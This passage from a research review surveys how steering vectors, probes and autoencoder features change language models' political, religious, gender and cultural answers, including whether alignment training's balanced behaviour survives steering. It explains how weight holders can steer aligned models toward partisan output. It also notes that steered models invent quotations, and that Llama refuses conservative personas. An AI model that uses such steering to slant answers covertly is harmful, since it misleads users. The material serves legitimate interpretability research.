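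Steering toward a party didn't always produce that party's position. When steered right, the model continued "Repealing Obamacare would" with higher costs for people with pre-existing conditions and a list of medical associations opposed to repeal. When steered left, it also opposed repeal, through a quotation attributed to the Democratic senator Harry Reid. The results were nearly backward on adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea with far more support among Democrats. Steering left produced a warning against it from Barack Obama, and steering right produced an argument that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. At least one steered answer took the wrong stance for its side in two of the five political examples that Tam prints. The tweets were labeled by their author's party, not by the position they took, so the vector may carry more information about who is speaking and how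 they speak than about the policies they support.

### Why ablation left a political lean

Tam also tried ablating the partisan direction. This worked as hoped on a prompt about Sanders, which the model completed with a plain description of a senator from Vermont who had run for president. The completion on a $15 minimum wage covered both gains for low-paid workers and possible job losses. But the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument, "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its completion on repealing Obamacare was a liberal argument that repeal would lead to a public health crisis.

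Tam suggests three explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The model may have a general lean to the left, from its training text or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers during alignment training. Such a lean could be spread across all its parameters, out of reach of a change to one direction at one layer.
- Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest.
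- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from information that the ablation left in place.

The other two explanations fit both errors, but a general lean to the left doesn't, because the Medicare completion leaned right. Zero along the direction also isn't necessarily the political center. Tam concludes that ablation weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality.

### Effects on questions outside politics

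The same vector also changed answers to questions that mention no policy or party. When Tam asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right, where it also stressed low costs. When asked about the American Dream, the left-steered model mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the mistreatment of people of color, while the right-steered model mentioned a conservative podcast and a book about liberty.

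Steering left or right made little difference to answers about which car to buy and how to power a home. Tam infers that the direction matters mainly on subjects that have cultural associations with one party. An operator who wants slanted answers only on politics could add a topic gate like Outcry's, but would have to decide whether subjects such as the American Dream count as political.

### Judgments, votes and pictures

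In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang (2026) applied Kim's method to other tasks and found that the same vector can have quite different effects.

In one task, Zhang had models label 240 political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Llama-2 labeled more of them conservative when steered left and more of them liberal when steered right, as if steering had moved the center it judged them against. Qwen 2.5 mostly behaved the same way. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, except that its pattern reversed when Zhang steered 32 attention heads rather than 8, 16, 64 or 96. So a vector that reliably moves a model's own writing to the left can shift its judgments of other people's writing in either direction.

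Steering barely changed how the models voted. Zhang told them to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, the models chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering right moved two models slightly toward Trump but made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden. Zhang suggests that the persona in the prompt may already have determined the answer, or that alignment training interferes with strongly conservative output. This matters to social scientists who use language models in place of survey respondents, because a model steered to the right may not vote like a conservative.

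Zhang also asked for neutral rewrites of political statements. Under strong leftward steering, the rewrite of a statement on privacy and student safety added a passage about "systemic oppression and discrimination", despite the instruction to be neutral. Equally strong rightward steering soon made the text incoherent.

One experiment in the thesis steers images. The model Janus-Pro generates an image as a series of tokens, using the same network it uses for text, so a steering vector from text can be applied while it generates an image. For the prompt "A politician", leftward steering gave softer, more relaxed faces, and rightward steering gave a stiff posture and a severe expression. For "Hillary Clinton", very strong leftward steering put her in the middle of a crowd, wearing a high-collared Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Chinese revolutionaries. Equally strong rightward steering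 gave her a black leather jacket and darkened the scene.

There are only a few of these pictures, and Zhang interpreted them by eye. They show that a text vector can change an image, but what the change means is less certain. The votes of Democrats and Republicans in Congress defined the vector, and neither a Zhongshan suit nor a leather jacket has much to do with those votes. Far from the center, steering along the vector may produce cultural stereotypes.

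Better evidence for a link between text and images comes from a second model, Qwen3-VL, which takes images as input. Zhang showed it official portraits of 550 members of Congress and applied the text-based probe to its activations. The readings correlated at 0.54 with the members' voting scores, although the model may have recognized some of the faces. For pictures members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58.

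### Steering in other languages

All of this work was in English. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each language. Every model's answers varied with the language. Answers in English tended to be the most left-wing and libertarian, while those in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often more centrist or right-wing.

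The political positions of current commercial models also vary between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left in all three languages, but some shifted much more than others. The same steering vector may therefore be applied to a different starting position in each language.

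Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, one of their seven models. They computed the mean difference between 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, then added it to the 256 attention heads that best distinguished the two. At a strength of 25, the model's average position in English moved toward the intended side with all 11 wordings. So the mean difference can steer this model, even though it performed poorly as a classifier in Tam's study.

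The English vector also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model encodes politics in a partly similar way across languages. But the number of unusable answers, such as refusals and irrelevant text, often rose sharply. The table shows how many of the test's 62 statements got unusable answers, on average, at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Steered right | Steered left |
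|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The leftward shift in Turkish was therefore measured on fewer than half of the statements. At a strength of 30, the model gave more than 34 unusable answers in Romanian in each direction. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that the model had less training data in some languages. That wouldn't explain why Turkish failed only when the vector pushed left, or why so few Slovenian answers were unusable at a strength of 25.

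Another possibility is that the English direction fits the other languages poorly. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods wrongly assume a political direction means the same thing in every language. Their method rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones, then computes a shared steering vector. At each word, it applies the vector at nearly full strength if the model gives one next word a very high probability, and weakly if many words are about equally likely.

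The researchers applied this method to two models with 7 billion parameters to reduce bias. Both moved closer to the center of the test. DeepSeek-LLM moved more than Mistral, whose results still varied more with the language. The rotation uses English as the reference, so it may also impose the way political ideas are arranged in English on languages whose speakers divide politics differently.

### Is one left-right line enough?

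Most of these vectors represent politics as a single line from left to right. This describes members of the US Congress fairly well, because their party, economic views and social views usually go together. It works less well elsewhere. France's National Front, for example, has a reputation as a far-right party but has supported left-leaning economic policies.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use that example to argue for several axes. They took four from an online political quiz called 8values:

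| Axis | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

To build the contrastive pairs, the researchers collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics, such as taxes, immigration and abortion. GPT-4o wrote statements about each headline from opposite ends of an axis. They computed vectors for each axis in eight open-weight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using mean differences, probes and a third method that finds the direction along which the pairs vary most. The probes were the most accurate at telling left from right, with average scores between 92% and 96% across the eight models.

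The vectors showed how a single axis can mix up different ideas. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the third method's vectors for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing one, pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28 the similarity had dropped to −0.17. At layer 20, statements in favor of free markets lay close to statements in favor of civil liberty. Libertarians hold both views, but a left-right axis places them on opposite sides.

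Hu and colleagues credit their framework with separating these concepts, but they used the same method at both layers, so the separation must come mainly from the model's own processing. The overlap in the early layers may not be very political, because even left-wing and right-wing statements about the economy had almost the same activations there. A vector from those layers could reflect features of the wording that the two sets of pairs share. A vector's meaning therefore depends on the layer it comes from.

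The comparison with a single left-right probe is stronger evidence for using several axes. The single probe did well on statements like those in its training data, but lost accuracy on new statements based on 8values and a second questionnaire. The probes for the separate axes stayed accurate on the new statements. The test may favor these probes somewhat, because the definitions of the four axes also came from 8values.

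Hu and colleagues also steered Mistral-7B, this time through layers 15 to 25, and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model summarized both sides. When steered toward equality, it answered that inherited wealth may not reflect a person's effort or value to society. When steered toward the market at a strength of 1.5, it gave a hedged answer in favor of inheritance. At 2 it answered "That's absolutely right!", and at 2.5 it produced strings such as "fully support agree agree".

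A related test looked at which words Mistral favored at each layer when judging higher taxes on the rich. Steering it to the right made negative words rank highest until the last two layers, where the beginning of "subjective" replaced them, as in a refusal to judge a subjective question. In Llama 3 8B, steering against a statement's slant made the word "neutral" more likely. Steering can therefore change a model's internal leaning without changing the answer the user sees.

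These examples are all economic, so they don't show whether steering a model toward pro-market positions also changes its positions on policing or religion. Steering economic positions separately would be the main practical benefit of having four vectors instead of one.

Experiments with prompts suggest that some combinations of economic and social views are hard to get from models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) assigned models personas from each quarter of the Political Compass. When the persona was both authoritarian and left-wing, models expressed its left-wing views much more reliably than its authoritarian ones. They rarely refused to answer, and instead gave answers that didn't fit the persona. Bućan and colleagues' audit of commercial models found a similar tendency to pair left-wing economics with progressive social views. A single left-right vector builds in this pairing.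 Using separate vectors for economic and social views might avoid it, or might be limited by the same associations inside the model.

Even a direction that works well on American data combines many narrower themes. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 18 into 32,768 features, with only 64 active at once. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting the party of a tweet's author, five were recognizable political themes. One responded to voting rights and the defense of democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, and its top 30 tweets were all by Republicans. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares a base model with its aligned version, labels this feature "anti-Biden rhetoric". Part of what the probe learned as "Republican" may therefore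 be opposition to a particular president, so the probe could be less accurate once a different party is in power.

### Beyond American politics

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a left-right direction learned from American politicians also applies abroad. They asked Llama-2 to write statements as lawmakers from 411 parties outside the United States, then applied the probes they had trained on members of Congress. They compared the results with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research database on political parties. The overall correlation was 0.53, well below the 0.87 for American lawmakers.

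The correlation varied widely by country. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but in some other countries it was weak or even negative. A negative correlation means that the probes tended to put the parties in the wrong order. Each country's figure is uncertain because a country may have only a handful of parties. The model may also know little about small parties abroad, so the failures could reflect missing knowledge as well as a different kind of politics. Either way, someone who steers a model with an American vector can't assume that "right" will mean the local right. This test also only involved reading activations, and Kim and colleagues didn't steer text about foreign politics.

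*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) started from local parties instead. It had models vote on real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and compared their votes with those of the parties. It then placed models and parties on two axes that political scientists use for Europe, an economic one from left to right and a cultural one from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The study measured the models' positions but did not steer them.

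*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) builds probes and vectors for individual parties instead of a general left-right axis, using the statements and comments that parties supply to voting-advice websites in English, German and Dutch. This avoids having to classify a party as left or right when it is left-wing on pensions and right-wing on immigration. But a vector for one party can't be expected to work in another country, or for the same party after it changes its program.

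### Do the results hold for larger models?

The language models that Kim, Tam, Gurgurov, Hu and Zhang steered with text had at most 8 billion parameters. Steering also works in much larger models, but the political results may differ there.

Hu and colleagues found that left-wing and right-wing economic statements were easier to tell apart in the activations of Llama 3 8B than in those of the 3-billion-parameter version. If that trend continues, larger models should have cleaner political directions. But Tam suggests that a larger model might spread partisanship over several layers, which would make steering at a single layer less effective. Newer alignment training could also remove some of the specific effects, such as the invented quotations.

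Gurgurov and colleagues measured models with up to 70 billion parameters, although they steered only the 8-billion one. Within each family, the larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. Some of this trend may come from small models answering almost at random, which makes them look moderate because their answers cancel out. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the smallest Gemma 3 model landed near the center of the Political Compass while its individual answers matched the expected direction no better than chance.

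Differences between languages didn't disappear with model size either. In Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, 28 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis in the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 53 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The increase may partly reflect steadier answers, which make small differences easier to detect. But even in a larger model, a vector built from English text could still need a separate check in every language before it is relied on.

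## Why can a model trained to sound balanced still be steered?

Alignment training changes what a model writes by default, but it seems to leave intact much of what the model has learned about politics. Most of the models in the steering experiments had already gone through this training. Llama 3.1 8B allows a direct comparison because Meta released both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an aligned model, which is the base model after further training to follow instructions and norms of conduct.

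### Before and after alignment training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave both versions the same 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences about contested policies, historical events, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and then repeated itself. The aligned model described a proposed reform that would extend health coverage to all citizens, without taking a side. The base model didn't always lean right. It described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege", while the aligned model described it as a complex topic and gave arguments for and against.

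Tam then measured how far each prompt's activation at layer 18 lay along the partisan direction, which a probe had learned from lawmakers' tweets. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Different autoencoder features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

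The range of scores shrank more than fourfold, but a range depends only on its two most extreme values, and the highest base score came from a single prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The standard deviation, which uses all 84 prompts, fell a little more than threefold.

Nearly all of the aligned model's scores are positive, which would suggest a Republican slant that its text didn't have. Tam traced about two-thirds of the average score to a constant, the same for every prompt, that the sparse autoencoder had learned from the tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to numbered points, citations and formal wording. Republicans used this style more often in the tweets, and alignment training teaches models to write in it, so the score reflects format as well as politics.

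### The silent policy features

In the base model, the five political features from Tam's earlier study fired only occasionally. The anti-Biden feature fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a social-justice feature fired on six prompts, including ones about abortion, healthy breakfasts and buying a car. In the aligned model, none of the five fired on any of the 84 prompts.

The aligned model still had these features. All five responded to lawmakers' tweets, as Tam had found, but the 84 prompts didn't activate them strongly enough to show up. The autoencoder sets all but the 64 strongest features to zero, so a weak signal looks the same as no signal.

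Tam also steered both models with single features. Steered with the anti-Biden feature, the base model called the federal government's diversity, equity and inclusion programs "a joke", while the aligned model wrote that the programs "are designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". A feature for progressive advocacy changed the aligned model's output only slightly. The model mentioned historical barriers but kept its neutral tone. *The Neutral Mask* concludes from results like these that alignment training severed the causal link between the political features and the text.

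The published examples only weakly support such a strong claim. Only one of the three political examples shows a clear change of stance, even in the base model. In the other two, the progressive feature pushed the base model toward positions it already took without steering: that diversity programs are a good idea and that abortion access is a right. Tam also doesn't report how often the text changed.

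### Why the whole direction works better than one feature

Tam had already steered the aligned model along the whole partisan direction, at the same layer, and made it call Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers". That steering should have failed if alignment training had cut the link completely.

Much of the explanation is probably that a single feature is a far weaker push toward either party. If w is the partisan direction and d is a feature's direction scaled to length 1, then steering along d with strength α changes the partisan score by

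change in score = α(d·w)

Steering with a feature moves the partisan score a lot only if the feature points nearly the same way as the partisan direction. At a strength of 6, steering along the whole partisan direction moved the score by 12.00. The anti-Biden feature moved it by 1.46 toward the Republican side, and the progressive feature moved it by 1.28 toward the Democratic side. Each feature had roughly a tenth of the effect because most of the push went into something other than partisanship. These numbers follow from the geometry alone and are identical for both models, so they measure how unequal the pushes were but not how the text changed.

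Research on other subjects also suggests that steering one feature at a time is a weak test. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that autoencoders often split one concept among several similar features. The methods they compared steer with a hundred or more features at once. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, showed that features need different steering strengths, so a strength that works for one may be too weak for another.

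Tam's method of choosing features by how they responded to tweets also matters, because features chosen by the text that activates them often do little to the output, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. In a Gemma 2 model, one feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but weaker pushes with it had no useful effect and stronger ones made the model repeat "school" over and over. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well.

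None of this explains why the anti-Biden feature changed the base model's answer but not the aligned model's. Alignment training probably did make the output less sensitive to this kind of steering, so the link between the feature and the output is better described as "weakened" than "severed".

The prompt format may also have played a part. In Tam's first study, the aligned model continued the unfinished sentences in the style of a news article or web page. In *The Neutral Mask*, it started a fresh answer, as a chatbot would. If the two studies did present their prompts differently, the balanced style may have been stronger in the second, since alignment training mostly uses conversations. Tam included the whole direction in the second study as a control but published no text from it, so the outputs can't be compared.

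### Did the base model have the same partisan direction?

The main weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model. The base model may represent partisanship along a somewhat different line, so its scores may mix partisanship with other things. Tam acknowledges this and warns against reading the base scores as partisan. The extremes do look political. The base model completed the Heritage Foundation prompt in the foundation's own voice and wrote as "we" for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose prompt had the lowest score. But without a probe trained on the base model, the study can't show that alignment training preserved a direction that was already there. Together with the earlier steering results, it does show that the aligned model has a partisan direction.

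*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two versions of Llama and found that the direction for truthfulness was nearly the same in both, while the direction for refusal had changed a great deal. The direction for partisanship could follow either pattern, so these results don't show how much post-training changes it.

Some behavioral evidence suggests that political leanings form early in training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked each version about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to even out the effects of wording and chance. On eight policy issues, the base model leaned the same way as every later version,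 and the versions differed mainly in how strongly they leaned. Outside politics, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found that preferences that persist when a question is reworded mostly form in the first stage of training and are harder to remove afterward.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that base models from three families scored near zero on political questionnaires, and that instruction tuning moved them left. The two findings may be compatible, because base models are bad at following questionnaire instructions and their near-zero scores may come from inconsistent answers. Later training could reveal a lean that was already there, strengthen it, or both. Neither study looked at activations.

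### Why Llama refuses more than Gemma

Some models are easier to steer than others after alignment training. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared the aligned Llama 3.1 8B with the similarly sized Gemma 2 9B to measure what they call ideological depth, meaning how reliably a model follows political instructions without refusing and how many political features it holds. They used 1,000 questions with two possible answers, one of them liberal, building steering vectors from 874 and testing the models on the other 126.

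The researchers first tried every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1. Gemma's probability of giving the liberal answer ranged from about 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%. Multipliers aren't comparable across models, so this alone doesn't prove that Llama resists steering more. The researchers then pushed both models harder toward conservative answers, up to a multiplier of −5. Gemma gave more and more conservative answers and almost never refused. Llama mostly refused more often, with refusals and other missing answers averaging between 5.5% and 10.5% across four versions of the test. Both models started out mostly liberal, so the experiment is more informative about steering right than about steering left.

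Prompting produced similar results. Gemma took on both a liberal and a conservative persona, while Llama often refused the conservative one, especially on socially contentious topics. But when the prompt also contained arguments, Gemma's conservative answers were somewhat less consistent than Llama's, so a model that is easy to steer doesn't necessarily express a stable set of conservative views.

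Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' features. About 7.3 times as many features fired in Gemma as in Llama on an average test statement. They describe these as political features, but the count includes every feature that fired, whether political or not. When they kept only the features that best distinguished the two kinds of answer, they had 71 for Gemma and 16 for Llama. Gemma's features also carried more information about politics. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of the active features, failed to assign a topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

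Some of this gap may come from the autoencoders. Different teams trained the two, and the researchers applied Llama's to the aligned model although it was trained on the base model. The number of active features also depends on how strongly an autoencoder's training favors sparsity. Kabir and colleagues reply that the two autoencoders were the same size and were trained on similar kinds of text. This makes the comparison fairer, but the autoencoders could still explain some of the gap.

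They argue that Llama refuses because it lacks the features it needs to answer as a conservative, not because of fixed safety rules. To test this, they set Gemma's 71 features to zero. Gemma then refused more often on most topics, up to 17% of the time on one. But they report no control that removed 71 other features, so general damage to the model could have had the same effect. They acknowledge that some of the failures may reflect a lost ability to follow instructions.

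For Llama, safety training seems the more likely explanation:

- The questions only required the letter A or B. A model that understood conservative views poorly would be more likely to pick the wrong letter than to refuse.
- The refusals clustered on socially contentious topics, where safety training would be expected to make a model cautious.
- Other experiments had no trouble getting conservative answers from Llama 3.1 8B. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the aligned version to the right in English, none of its answers to the Political Compass Test were unusable.

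The two explanations can also work together. A model may refuse when it has trouble with a question, but only because its training made refusal the fallback. Removing 71 randomly chosen features from Gemma would be a simple check of how much of the effect was specific to politics.

### What trained balance guarantees

The aligned Llama will probably describe both sides when someone asks it an open-ended political question in English without steering it. This is a real benefit of alignment training, but it is known to hold only under conditions like those researchers have tested. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models argue for a position, argue against it and write neutrally, on 14 topics in 16 languages. It then measured where each neutral text fell between the two opposing ones. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, and the choice of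 model for 12%. A model that is balanced in English may therefore favor one side in another language.

A balanced answer can come from a model that sets its opinion aside or from one that has none. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) points out that tests of even-handedness can't distinguish the two, because they don't first establish the model's position.

A model has to tell the parties' views apart to summarize them fairly, so a partisan direction inside it may reflect only that knowledge. The base model in *The Neutral Mask* argued for the left on some prompts and for the right on others, even though the title suggests an underlying partisan leaning. Tam also worries that an aligned model could shift toward the user's politics over a long conversation as it picks up clues about the user. That is plausible, but 84 separate prompts can't test it.

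Anyone who holds a model's weights can still try to steer it after it has been trained to sound balanced. That training may make some attempts less effective or lead to more refusals, but it didn't stop Tam from steering the aligned Llama toward either party. Erasing the model's political knowledge might prevent this, but the model then couldn't explain what a party stands for. A developer's published test of balance therefore applies only to the model as released, and people who use the model through someone else's app would need a test of that app.

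## Does steering work for religion, gender and culture?

Steering can change how a small model answers questions about cultural values, but a vector meant to change one set of values usually changes another set as well. Experiments on gender have changed pronouns and tone, but they didn't test the views models express on gender roles. There is the least evidence for religion, although free software already includes a religious-to-secular axis.

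### Religion

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, measured associations between religion and violence inside five models with up to 9 billion parameters, but didn't steer the models. They gave the models short sentences about five religions, such as "This is the Quran", and recorded the 20 sparse autoencoder features that responded most strongly to each one. They did the same with terms such as "terrorist" and "extremist", then counted the features that each religion shared with the violent terms.

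For comparison across models, each religion's score is its count divided by the average count for all five religions in the same model, multiplied by 100. Islam scored highest in every model, between 109 and 122, while the other four scored between 90 and 106.

The differences behind these scores can be tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, Islam shared 12 features with the violent terms, while Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism shared 11 each. Much of the overlap may also be unrelated to violence. In Gemma 2 2B, the sentences about Christianity shared 40 features with one another and 37 with the violent terms. If the sentences all had the same simple form, many of these features may respond to that form. The figures for Gemma 2 9B are inconsistent, because Islam alone shared 22 features with the violent terms, while the total for all five religions is 18.

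The researchers also searched for 12 crime-related words in the texts that activate each religion's features. Islam had the highest share of texts containing these words in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism ranked first in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The link between Islam and violence therefore depends partly on the model and the measure. It also isn't evidence that strengthening a feature for Islam would make a model write about violence. Steering with that feature would test this directly, and anyone who uses such a feature to give a model a Muslim outlook should check for this side effect.

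*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared how models judge spiritual and natural claims, such as whether a village's summer fever comes from the spirits of its burial ground or from its goat pens. In an exploratory test, a steering vector raised the ratings of spiritual claims by 38 points, but it also raised those of natural claims by 22, so much of the effect may have been a greater tendency to accept any claim. Guan doesn't count the test as evidence of how models represent spiritual belief.

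Prompts had a clearer effect. Guan tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they answered as themselves, their average confidence in religious beliefs ranged from 2.1 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the prompt described a survey participant who held the belief and asked the model to answer as that person, the averages rose to 5.1–5.5, close to the participants' own 5.4.

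But in playing believers, the models exaggerated how firmly people hold their beliefs. After a trusted expert called the workings of a religious belief "a mystery", the human participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points on average. The models' confidence hardly changed, with shifts between −0.25 and 0.09.

Datasets also exist for steering toward single faiths. The 36 sets of yes-or-no questions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* include one on whether the model subscribes to Christianity and another on Hinduism. The thesis finds that a vector is more reliable when its contrastive pairs point in similar directions and when the two groups of activations separate clearly along it. Someone building a vector for a faith could check both conditions before using it.

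Even a reliable vector of this kind might do less than its name suggests. The questions contrast a Christian with someone who isn't one, so the vector may mostly represent religiousness in general. If the vectors for Christianity and Hinduism were very similar, neither would be much use for moving a model from one faith to the other. Steering may also make a model profess a faith when asked without changing its advice on marriage, money or grief.

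### Gender

A "gender vector" can change whom the text is about, how gendered its style is, and what it says about gender roles. These three vary independently. The sentence "She told the board that mothers belong at home" has a female subject, a blunt style and a traditional view of gender roles. If the contrastive pairs come from asking a model to write first as a feminine person and then as a masculine one, they will probably differ in all three ways, and the vector will mix them.

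*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tests steering for gender by intervening on neurons, the individual units inside a model's feed-forward networks, instead of using a steering vector. The researchers ran feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and picked out the neurons that responded mainly to one category. Then they prompted the models to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. Because the prompt already asked for the right form, the experiment measures what the intervention adds to a prompt.

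The method had little effect on the share of gendered words. On the larger of two datasets, the share of feminine words in Llama's feminine rewrites rose by 0.89 percentage points, or about one extra feminine word in every six 20-word sentences. The share of masculine words in its masculine rewrites rose by 0.33 points. For Qwen, the increases were 0.17 points for feminine words and 0.02 for masculine words. Neutral wording was harder to produce. Its share rose by 0.22 points in one of four tests and fell or stayed the same in the other three. Two older methods made bigger changes, but often in the wrong direction. One of them lowered the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites by 3.8 points.

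Two human annotators noticed a larger improvement. They found the intended gender in about 86% of the rewrites made by prompting alone and in about 97% of those that also used the intervention. They disagreed about whether the intervention helped rewrites keep the original idea. One thought the share that did so rose from 98% to 100%, while the other thought it fell from 93% to 86%.

On the larger dataset, most of the gender neurons were in the first three layers, whereas political steering has worked best in the middle layers. The early position makes sense because gender here appears mostly in pronouns and job titles, but it also suggests that these neurons have little to do with opinions.

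In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied how the style of a request affects a model's answer. They collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. The four models they tested often answered the first version in simpler language.

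In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe at layer 5 told the two versions apart with 98.8% accuracy. The researchers then steered the model along the style direction at that layer. Mild steering toward the women-associated style gave coherent text with more hedging, while strong steering made the text incoherent. They judged the results by reading examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 had added the hedges and tag questions, and a probe at layer 1 could already distinguish the versions 96.2% of the time, presumably from the words themselves. Human raters also found the women-associated versions less realistic, rating them 3.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions. The probe may therefore have detected awkward rewriting as well as style.

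Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for the writer's gender, but another of their experiments is evidence against this. Telling the models to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name had almost no effect on the text, and a probe could identify the gender of the name only 71.7% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the models respond to hedging itself, regardless of who the writer is. As Van Koevering and Field acknowledge, their results should hold for anyone who writes this way. So "hedging vector" would be a better name for this direction than "feminine vector".

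Neither experiment tested the third sense, views on gender roles. A test could ask a steered model about childcare, careers and leadership while keeping the people and style of the questions the same. Without such a test, a user can't assume that a vector that increases hedging or the use of "she" also changes the model's views on these roles. Political vectors may be more relevant to those views, since they have already shifted essays on abortion.

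### Cultural values

The evidence is stronger for culture, at least when "culture" means answers to survey questions. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and a well-known map that places countries on two axes:

- **Traditional to secular-rational:** the importance of God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and respect for authority.
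- **Survival to self-expression:** security, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust in other people.

Models often refuse to answer such questions or choose a middle answer. The researchers therefore turned them into 600 dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to build the vectors and half to test them.

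They didn't have the models write an answer. Instead, they compared the scores that a model gives to the letters of the two options just before it answers:

P = eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ)

Here s is the score for the secular or self-expressive option and t is the score for the other one. P is 0.5 when the model has no preference and approaches 1 as it more strongly favors the first option. Averaging P over many dilemmas and rescaling the result places the model on the same map as the countries.

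The vector for each axis is a mean difference between the two options and contains no information about any country. The researchers combined it with a prompt that described a typical person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. The Indian person was called Aarav, and the prompt listed his views on God, abortion and the other survey topics. The table shows each model's distance from the country's real position for two of the four countries, where lower is better.

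| Model | Country | No intervention | Detailed prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |

Combining the prompt with the vector worked very well for Qwen and only slightly for Llama. For Gemma and Denmark, the prompt alone did better. On average, the combination also came closer to the target countries than the vector alone.

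These figures make steering look somewhat better than it is. For each model and country, the researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country's position on a set of practice dilemmas. They did not tune the prompt in this way. Some improvement is to be expected when the strength can be tuned toward a known target. The method also requires the survey data to set that strength.

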